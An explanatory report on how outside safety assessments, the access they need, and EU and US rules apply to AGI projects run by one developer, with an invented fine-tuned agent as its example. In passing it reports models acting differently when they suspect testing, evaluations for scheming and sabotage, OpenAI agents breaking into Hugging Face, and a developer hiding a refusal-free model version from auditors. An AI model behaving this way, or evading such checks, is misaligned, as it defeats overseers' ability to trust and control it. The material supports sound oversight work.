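# Outside safety assessment of a single-developer AGI project, and the access it requires

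## What an outside safety assessment is, and what changes when the developer is one person

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Most organisations pursuing it are companies with large research staffs, but some people try to build it alone or with a few helpers, and a few of them ask outsiders to check whether the result is safe. In an outside safety assessment, an assessor (a person or body that does not answer to the developer) examines the system, or the project around it, and reports the findings.

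Nearly all published guidance on such assessments grew out of work with large laboratories. Its vocabulary carries over fairly well to a one-person project. But the guidance generally assumes that the developer owns the model and employs staff whom an assessor can interview, and a lone developer may do neither.

### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

People use "assessment", "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, and a developer who advertises an "audit" may have had something much weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the four terms. Assessment is the broadest and covers any attempt, however informal, to find out what an AI system or its developer is like. It consists of evaluation, verification or both. A tester who gives a model two hundred programming problems and counts the working solutions is evaluating it. Verification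 means checking a specific claim. For example, if the developer states that training used 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the assessor checks that figure against the training logs.

An audit is a stricter kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on its statements or know that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors of the leading AI companies need deep and secure access to information the public cannot see. They wrote that such auditing did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted one review as an early instance, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that review METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Most of what a lone developer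 can obtain is more safely called an assessment than an audit.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues concerns "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. They count as a developer anyone who trains a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, either through further training or through new features such as tool use. A person who builds new software around a leading company's model could therefore qualify as a frontier developer without owning any model. Someone who trains a small model from scratch probably would not.

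An assessor needs more than separate ownership to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and can sustain the work over time. It also summarises the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation: open-ended querying of the system, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Those cases involved institutions, but the same problem can arise when the developer is one person. An assessor who tests a system on the developer's own computer,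 through an account that the developer can close, does not control the infrastructure either.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives three reasons for inviting outside assessment: to confirm safety claims, to add methods independent of the developer's, and to bring in expertise the developer lacks. The third reason probably matters most for a developer working alone, who is unlikely to be a specialist in both network security and biological weapons.

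### Four kinds of access

What an assessor can learn depends heavily on what the developer can hand over. The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI.

With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. For example, the assessor might ask a chatbot in fifty different wordings for help breaking into a server, and count how often it complies.

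Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Suppose the chatbot refused but gave the opening word of a compliant answer a probability of 40 per cent. The assessor then has reason to think that a small change of wording would make it comply, which the refusal alone would not have revealed.

With white-box access, an assessor can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data). For example, the assessor can fine-tune a copy on harmless examples of compliance and then repeat a dangerous request that the model had refused. If the copy gives competent instructions that the examples did not contain, the model already had the knowledge when it refused.

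Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. An assessor who searches the training data may find the questions from a public exam on which the developer reports a high score. This access can be combined with any of the other types, but by itself it doesn't let the assessor test the model's behaviour, because it doesn't include querying the model.

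Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues' division suits small projects better, because a person who builds on someone else's published model often has all of the weights but hardly any of the training data.

Most outside evaluators of leading systems received only black-box access as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. The developers of those systems have more to show and choose not to, whereas a lone developer may be willing to show more but have nothing more to show.

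### Four kinds of single-developer project

The phrase "I built an AGI" can refer to very different things, and an assessor needs to know early on what actually exists.

| Project | What exists to examine | Who holds the weights | Deepest access to the model that the developer can grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold around a rented model | Instructions to the model, scaffold code, stored memory, logs | The company that rents out the model | Black-box, or grey-box if the company exposes some internals |
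| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Altered weights, the original model, fine-tuning data and code | The developer; anyone can download the original | White-box |
| New architecture trained from scratch | Weights, training code, data, logs | The developer alone | White-box |
| Written design | Text, diagrams, perhaps fragments of code | Nobody, since no weights exist | None |

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps. Many developers rent the model inside it, which runs on its owner's machines and is reached through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These developers can't give an assessor white-box access, because another company owns the weights. The assessor can still read every line of the scaffold, which in such a project is the developer's own contribution. The provider may also change what runs behind the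 API. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists among common faults provider-side configuration changes that alter a model's behaviour and are hard to detect from overall scores.

An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the weights for anyone to download. A developer who fine-tunes such a model can give the assessor a complete copy of the result. The assessor can also download the original and run the same tests on both to see what the fine-tuning changed. Neither the developer nor the assessor has the original training data unless the maker published that too.

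Both of these projects are built on someone else's base model, and Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the base model has also been audited. A lone developer cannot commission an audit of the base model. The most an assessor can do is look for earlier assessments of it and state what nobody has checked.

A single developer who trains a system from scratch controls every part of it and, if willing, can give assessors access to everything. But assessors have built their tools for inspecting internals around familiar architectures. If the architecture is unfamiliar, they may have to write new tools before white-box access is of much use.

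If a system exists only as a written design, reviewers have only an argument to assess. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. Its recommendations suggest that reviewers need the claim, the decision it supports, the exact version of the system, the conditions of use (who has access, which tools and networks the system can reach, who oversees it) and the evidence. The designer can state the claim and describe the intended conditions, but there is no version to identify and no behaviour to cite. A reviewer can therefore only judge whether the reasoning is coherent and suggest tests to run if someone builds the system.

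### A request for review: AIGES

Some small projects publicly ask for outside review. In August 2026, an account named massdesires0002 had one project on Manifund, a website where people seek grants, with the status "pending grant agreement signature". Under that project, the developer had posted *AIGES*, a request for independent technical and commercial review.

The developer describes AIGES as an experimental AI system with a "unified organism architecture" that integrates eleven functions. Among them are perception, prediction, risk evaluation, decision-making, memory, self-diagnosis and "controlled self-correction". These are the developer's own descriptions, and the request includes no test results that would bear on them either way. It asks reviewers to judge nine points:

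- technical viability
- architectural coherence
- reproducibility
- the evidence for current capabilities
- limitations and failure modes
- differences from existing approaches
- possible real-world applications
- commercial viability
- what remains necessary before the developer makes stronger claims

The developer invites criticism, declines endorsement, and proposes that others judge AIGES by evidence they can reproduce. Those are good terms for a reviewer, but the developer would share technical material only in stages and under a confidentiality agreement.

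The nine points do not include safety, although they cover failure modes, which are closely related, and the developer expects the findings to cover risks. The developer does not claim that AIGES is an AGI, or state how many people work on it or what model, if any, it runs on. A safety assessor would therefore have to begin by asking which row of the table above applies. The assessor would also have to ask what "self-correction" means. It might mean that the software retries a failed step, or that the system rewrites its own code or weights, in which case the system could change during the test.

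### An invented example

In this invented example, one person working alone downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters (weights) and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of text. At two bytes per parameter, the fine-tuned model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The maker of the base model did not publish its training data. The developer then writes a scaffold that stores notes from one session to the next and lets the model search the web, fill in online forms and send messages. The developer believes the result is an early AGI and asks an outsider to confirm that it is safe to release.

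This system is an agent under the definitions of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, because it uses tools, runs in a loop, and works out for itself how to complete a task. Meeting that definition does not establish whether it is an early AGI or whether it is safe.

### What the assessor is being asked

"Is it safe?" combines several questions. The International Network tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they run anything. It distinguishes between tests of capability, safeguards, propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and the help a system gives its users. An assessor of the invented project might accept some of the following questions and decline others.

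**Does the system do what the developer claims?** Nobody can verify a claim of "early AGI" until the developer and the assessor replace it with something measurable, such as completing 60 out of 100 listed office tasks without help. Running the unaltered base model in the same scaffold would show how much the fine-tuning contributed. A poor score would refute the claim but would not show that the system is safe, since an agent far short of AGI can still delete a user's files or send private data to a stranger.

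**Could it cause serious harm?** This question covers what the system can do, especially for someone who means harm. An assessor can test whether it produces working attack code, or compare people who have the system with people who have only a web search. In the invented case, anyone can already download the base model, so the useful comparison is between what a malicious user can do with the finished system and with the base model alone. Harm may also come without malice. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence on AI among the risks auditors should cover, and a system that remembers its user from one day to the next is a plausible place to look for it.

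**Does the model tend to misbehave?** A model that can deceive its user may rarely do so, and one too weak to do much damage may try constantly, so ability and tendency need different tests. Tendencies are harder to measure, partly because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested.

**Is it secured?** At a large laboratory, a thief's obvious target is the weights. In the invented project, stealing the weights would gain a thief only what fine-tuning added to a public model. The scaffold is a more tempting target because it holds the user's stored notes and the passwords for the tools. An intruder who altered the notes might also be able to steer what the agent does next.

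**Can outsiders rely on the developer to keep the agent under control?** Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a sound report on one system may mislead when the company runs many others. They allow an exception where a company does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. A one-person project may come close to that exception, if the assessor can establish that no other version is running. But it lacks much of what auditors would examine at a company, such as minutes of decisions and colleagues to interview in private. The person who writes the safety rules also grants the exceptions to them, and may be the only one able to switch the agent off, so the assessor has to find out what the agent can do while that person is asleep.

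## Finding out which laws and standards apply

None of the laws described below requires the developer in the invented example to hire an outside assessor, but the developer still has reason to check them. Releasing a model in the European Union can bring duties to document it, and publicly claiming to have built an AGI weakens the argument that the project is too small to be covered. The assessor also needs to know which laws apply, because readers may mistake a favourable report for legal approval.

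### Work before release

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. It can apply to a single person because its definition of a provider, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), includes any "natural or legal person" who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The developer doesn't have to live in the EU or charge for the model. They do have to supply it as part of a commercial activity, so someone who gives a model away as a hobby may have an argument that the Act doesn't apply to them.

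Two exclusions in Article 2 of the Act, both reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, matter to anyone still building a system. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the second exclusion still in place. Recital 25, in the copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, extends that exclusion to product-oriented research. The Act therefore doesn't apply while the invented developer trains and tests for months with a sale in mind, or while an assessor examines the unreleased system in a closed environment.

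The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. This matters for an agent that searches the web, fills in forms and sends messages. A test that lets the agent write to strangers, for example, may fall outside the exclusion. The developer can avoid the problem by using a simulated website and a dummy mailbox.

The Act can apply even to a model that is kept private. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its owner uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect people's rights. A developer who never published the model but used it to choose between applicants for a flat could fit that description.

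### Counting the training compute

Most of the remaining questions depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the most advanced models, above 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider in their own right only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

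For most language models, a simple approximation is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model uses roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its prediction, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The invented developer fine-tuned 8 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

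Suppose the maker of the base model reports training it on 15 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the original training, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If the developer can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines is instead a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for a base model without systemic risk. To reach that lower figure, the developer would have to fine-tune on about 700 billion tokens.

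A model trained from scratch comes much closer to the threshold. For this case the guidelines offer a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. A lone developer who spent $50,000 on a single run, renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each, would get 20,000 chip-hours. In one of its worked examples, the Commission takes the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of it. With those figures, the run would use about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a model of 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

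| Threshold | FLOP | Invented fine-tuning (9.6 × 10^19) | $50,000 run from scratch (3.6 × 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of the base model's compute | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2,500 times below | Does not apply |
| EU: substitute if that compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 350 times below | Does not apply |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1,000 times below | 2.8 times below |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 100,000 times below | 280 times below |
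| California SB 53: frontier model | 10^26 | 1,000,000 times below | 2,800 times below |

At the assumed price, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000, which a determined individual might raise. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. The rental price would have to fall below 90 cents an hour for $50,000 to buy 10^23 FLOP. An inexperienced developer will also probably achieve less than half the chips' peak speed, and so fall further short of 10^23 FLOP on that budget.

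Which compute counts depends on the threshold. Below the level of systemic risk, the guidelines include only compute that directly changed the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test they use a cumulative figure, which adds the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including examples the developer later discarded, and to train any existing weights built into the model. Compute used for safety tests is excluded. For the invented system, the cumulative total is roughly 7.2 × 10^23, about a fourteenth of the level that triggers the presumption. Providers must keep their estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error and record their assumptions, and an assessor should ask for that record.

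### When a small model still counts

The compute figures are only indicators. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a model below 10^23 FLOP may still be a general-purpose model if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. Conversely, the guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. For a modified model, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affected its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

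A real AGI would be general by any reading of the guidelines, however little compute was used to train it. A small compute figure therefore gives little protection to a developer who announces an AGI, if the claim is true. If it is false, the model may well fall outside these duties, but the developer is then advertising something untrue. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

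The Commission has shown little interest in regulating small projects. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission also raised the general-purpose threshold after consulting on a lower one, because the models between the two figures came from academic groups and non-profits doing research. That reasoning applies better to hobbyists and scholars than to a lone developer who intends to sell, although the higher threshold benefits them all. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

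### What a provider owes

The ordinary duties of a lone developer who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to people who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the developer modified an existing model, the documentation, policy and summary need to cover only the modification. None of these duties involves an outside assessor.

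Releasing the model as free and open source removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. A model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence allows only non-commercial use, or if people can reach it only through the developer's own website and that website carries advertisements.

Even open-source models require a copyright policy and a training summary, which may help an assessor of the invented project. The base model's training compute is above 10^23 floating-point operations, so its maker is probably a provider and would have to publish a summary of the training data. The summary is a poor substitute for the data itself, but it may show which kinds of sources the maker used. If the base model came out before 2 August 2025, its maker has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

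Outside evaluation applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code commit to testing the model themselves and having qualified independent evaluators test it too.

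The Code allows two exceptions. One applies when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The other applies when the signatory has searched early and properly but found no qualified evaluator, which is a real possibility because, as Brundage and colleagues note, there are so few. The Commission has also committed to taking into account, when it enforces the Act, that the supply of evaluators is still developing. Small and medium-sized firms may ask the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, for help meeting the evaluation commitments.

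The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with three levels of access. A lone developer far below 10^25 FLOP has no obligation under this part of the Code, but can use its terms for a voluntary assessment.

### When the Commission can demand access

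The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page), the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is not enough. It can also evaluate models classified as carrying systemic risks to investigate those risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and may fine a provider who refuses access.

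*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may extend to every level of access that the provider's employees have, which in a one-person project would mean everything the developer can access. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. If it sees an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, it can order the provider to keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

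These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. Judging by the compute figures, the maker of the invented project's base model is probably such a provider and the person who fine-tuned it is not. A developer who voluntarily hires an assessor gains no immunity. The Commission appoints its own experts, and when judging their independence it considers contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

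### High-risk uses

A separate part of the Act covers systems according to their intended use, whatever their size. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications and judging whether someone qualifies for a loan. An assistant that remembers its user and fills in web forms would fall under Annex III if the invented developer sold it to employers as a tool for ranking candidates, but not merely because it could be used that way.

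Even then, an outside check is rarely compulsory. Under Article 43, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including hiring and credit, go through "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and no outside body takes part. For biometrics, covered by point 1, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article lists either internal control or assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to judge conformity. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, which it then continues to monitor. A developer working alone would find the quality management system harder to produce, since it calls for written procedures that most one-person projects have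 never needed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises. This reduces the paperwork for a very small firm, but a system intended for a high-risk use remains high-risk even when one person sells it.

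### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it requires major AI companies to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not require an outside audit, but large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The invented system is about 140 times below the compute threshold, even when the base model's training is counted along with the fine-tuning.

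The final version of New York's RAISE Act concerns the same class of very large developer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) on the legal news site Mondaq. A developer with users in Illinois should also read the definitions in that state's SB 315 before release.

Two newer Californian laws concern the assessors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes one of them, SB 813, as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the developers they assess. It mentions no compute or revenue threshold, so small developers may be able to use the framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet hire such an organisation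 under it.

The governor signed AB 1405 at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis summarises an earlier version of the bill, which set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, but a public register would make it easier for a developer working alone to tell a serious assessor from someone who just sells seals of approval.

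At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press presents it as an arrangement among top technology firms (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord places no duty on lone developers and offers them no certificate, and most of them have no board.

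### Voluntary standards

A developer can choose to follow a standard even when no law requires it to. Three standards come up often; they cover different things, and none certifies that a model is safe.

AEF-1, the third-party evaluation standard whose minimum conditions appeared earlier, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded in December 2025 to coordinate their standards, according to Brundage and colleagues. AEF-1 governs the conditions of an evaluation, so an evaluation can meet the standard even if the model fails every test. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The invented developer could meet that requirement by handing over a copy of the weights and the scaffold. Giving up control of what the assessor tests and how the results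 are presented is harder for one person, especially when that person is paying for the evaluation and has years of work at stake.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the only one of the three under which certification bodies issue certificates. It covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits that make up an organisation's management system for AI. In principle an organisation of any size can apply, but internal audits have to be objective and impartial, so a lone developer would need someone else to carry them out. The certificate would show a buyer that the developer manages the work in an orderly way, but not whether the agent would send private data to a stranger.

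The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups risk management work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). One person can use it as a checklist in an afternoon or as the plan for a year's work. It recommends that people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments of it. The framework involves no certificate, so a developer who calls a project "NIST certified" has misunderstood it, and an assessor should correct the claim before it reaches the public.

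AEF-1 is the most useful of these for the invented project because the developer wants a finding about a system. The other two mainly describe how an organisation conducts itself, which is less relevant when the organisation is one person.

### The dispute over thresholds

Nearly every rule above exempts the lone developer because the project falls below a numerical threshold, and people disagree about whether these are the right thresholds. In an appendix on what should trigger an audit, Brundage and colleagues explain that lawmakers favour compute, revenue and spending because a developer can work out in advance whether a project will cross the threshold, and a regulator can check this without first testing the model. But all three measure what goes into a system or what it earns, when the concern is what it can do.

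Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. The early thresholds assumed that capability came mostly from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Brundage and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and the computing power used while a model runs now matter more than they did. The EU's cumulative figure includes reinforcement learning but not the computing power used while a model runs. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one, so a developer can give the smaller model much of the parent's ability and report only the small amount of compute used in the final step.

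The scaffold around a rented model shows the problem most clearly. Its developer has trained nothing, so its training compute is zero, and before launch so is its revenue. Yet of the four kinds of single-developer project, it is the most likely to have leading capabilities, because it runs on a leading company's model. That company may have had the model evaluated, but without this developer's tools, memory and permissions.

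A capability threshold would catch such a system. Brundage and colleagues set one for frontier systems, a one-year limit measured on general benchmarks. They admit several difficulties. If progress slowed, few systems would remain within the definition. A model trained on specialised data, say on viruses, could be dangerous and still score poorly on general tests. The threshold is also circular, since somebody has to test the system to find out whether anyone is obliged to test it. A lone developer would usually run that first test themselves, and could avoid an audit by doing it badly.

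The opposing objection is that audits cost too much. Brundage and colleagues accept that small startups without the capacity for even a basic audit "might forgo launching products". Some of those products would be harmless, so losing them would matter. Demand from reluctant clients could also encourage auditors to produce cheap, shallow reports. One remedy the paper mentions is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly.

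For single developers, a short screening test run by someone else seems the most sensible compromise, with a full assessment only for systems that do well on dangerous tasks or act on the world without supervision. Screening would still cost something, and somebody would have to decide which tasks count as dangerous. But it would at least examine the invented project's agent, which has web access, stored passwords and one person to supervise it. Compute thresholds already exempt that project because it falls below them by a factor of a thousand.

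## Choosing an assessor, a depth and a budget

The invented developer can decide how thorough an assessment should be, because no law requires them to commission one. But the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading AI companies costs far more than most individuals can pay, so a lone developer usually has to choose one or two questions and find someone who can answer them cheaply.

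### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing to permanent monitoring, and each level adds to the access of the one before it. The last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness |
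|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with its written reasoning and output probabilities; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and conduct | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
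| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks have never met | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

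At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests. A high assurance level doesn't mean the system is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

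The invented developer's fine-tuning took 9.6 × 10^19 operations. That would take about 70 hours on one H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is plausible for a beginner. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, the run costs about $175, or a few hundred dollars with some failed attempts. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost about 1,700 times as much as the successful run.

The ratio is so large because someone else paid for most of the system's abilities, and testing a model doesn't take less work just because its latest developer added little to it. At the same speed and price, the maker of the base model would have spent roughly $1.3 million on training it, and an AAL-1 audit would have cost a quarter to a half of that.

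A lone developer can offer deep access much more easily than high assurance. The invented developer could hand over the weights on a memory stick today, access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3. But a week's work with them would not reach AAL-3, which also requires years of monitoring and more than one accredited auditor. An honest assessor would report a short examination with white-box access and claim no level above AAL-1.

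A one-person project may be unable to get some of the assurance at the higher levels, whatever it spends. Auditors at AAL-3 look for hidden training runs by accounting for a company's computing power, and their conclusion covers only runs above an agreed size. Someone who can fine-tune a model for $175 on rented chips could make a second version, perhaps one that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and leave little evidence for the auditors to find.

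### Who does this work

The best-known assessors are small organisations that concentrate on the largest developers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

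For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). The assessments listed on METR's *Featured Research* page are all of models from large developers. METR tested some of these models, including ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the company's involvement. This suggests that METR may assess a public model without an arrangement with its developer if the model is important enough, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be.

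Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and its *Scheming research* page includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce researchers found in August that leading models act slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to.

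Governments also run their own assessors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI for a tendency to sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant at a leading AI laboratory, a role that has little in common with the invented developer's web assistant. The institute could read the Anthropic models' full written reasoning but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so even a government may have to accept unequal access. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

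Vals AI is a commercial firm that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic has hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded, is not a candidate. It is a think tank with no interest in carrying out audits itself, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

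It is unclear whether any of these organisations accepts requests from individuals. METR's page of assessments has no way for individuals to apply. A developer can still write to all of these organisations, but should not plan a release on the assumption that one will agree.

Demand for assessors already exceeds supply, as the title of Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) indicates. With assessors scarce, the focus on the few laboratories with the most capable models is understandable, but it leaves a gap. Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through companies that deploy it, such as banks and news organisations, rather than through the laboratories that build it.

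Even a willing assessor may lack some of the necessary skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team. A lone developer has filled all those roles, perhaps badly, so a reviewer who knows only machine learning might miss a mistake in how the agent stores passwords.

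### What OpenAI's agreements show about terms

The laboratories' contracts with assessors are the best available guide to which terms matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR supplied two of the three outside investigators and took no payment from OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, reported that the investigators had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

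On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can see saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, and speak to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

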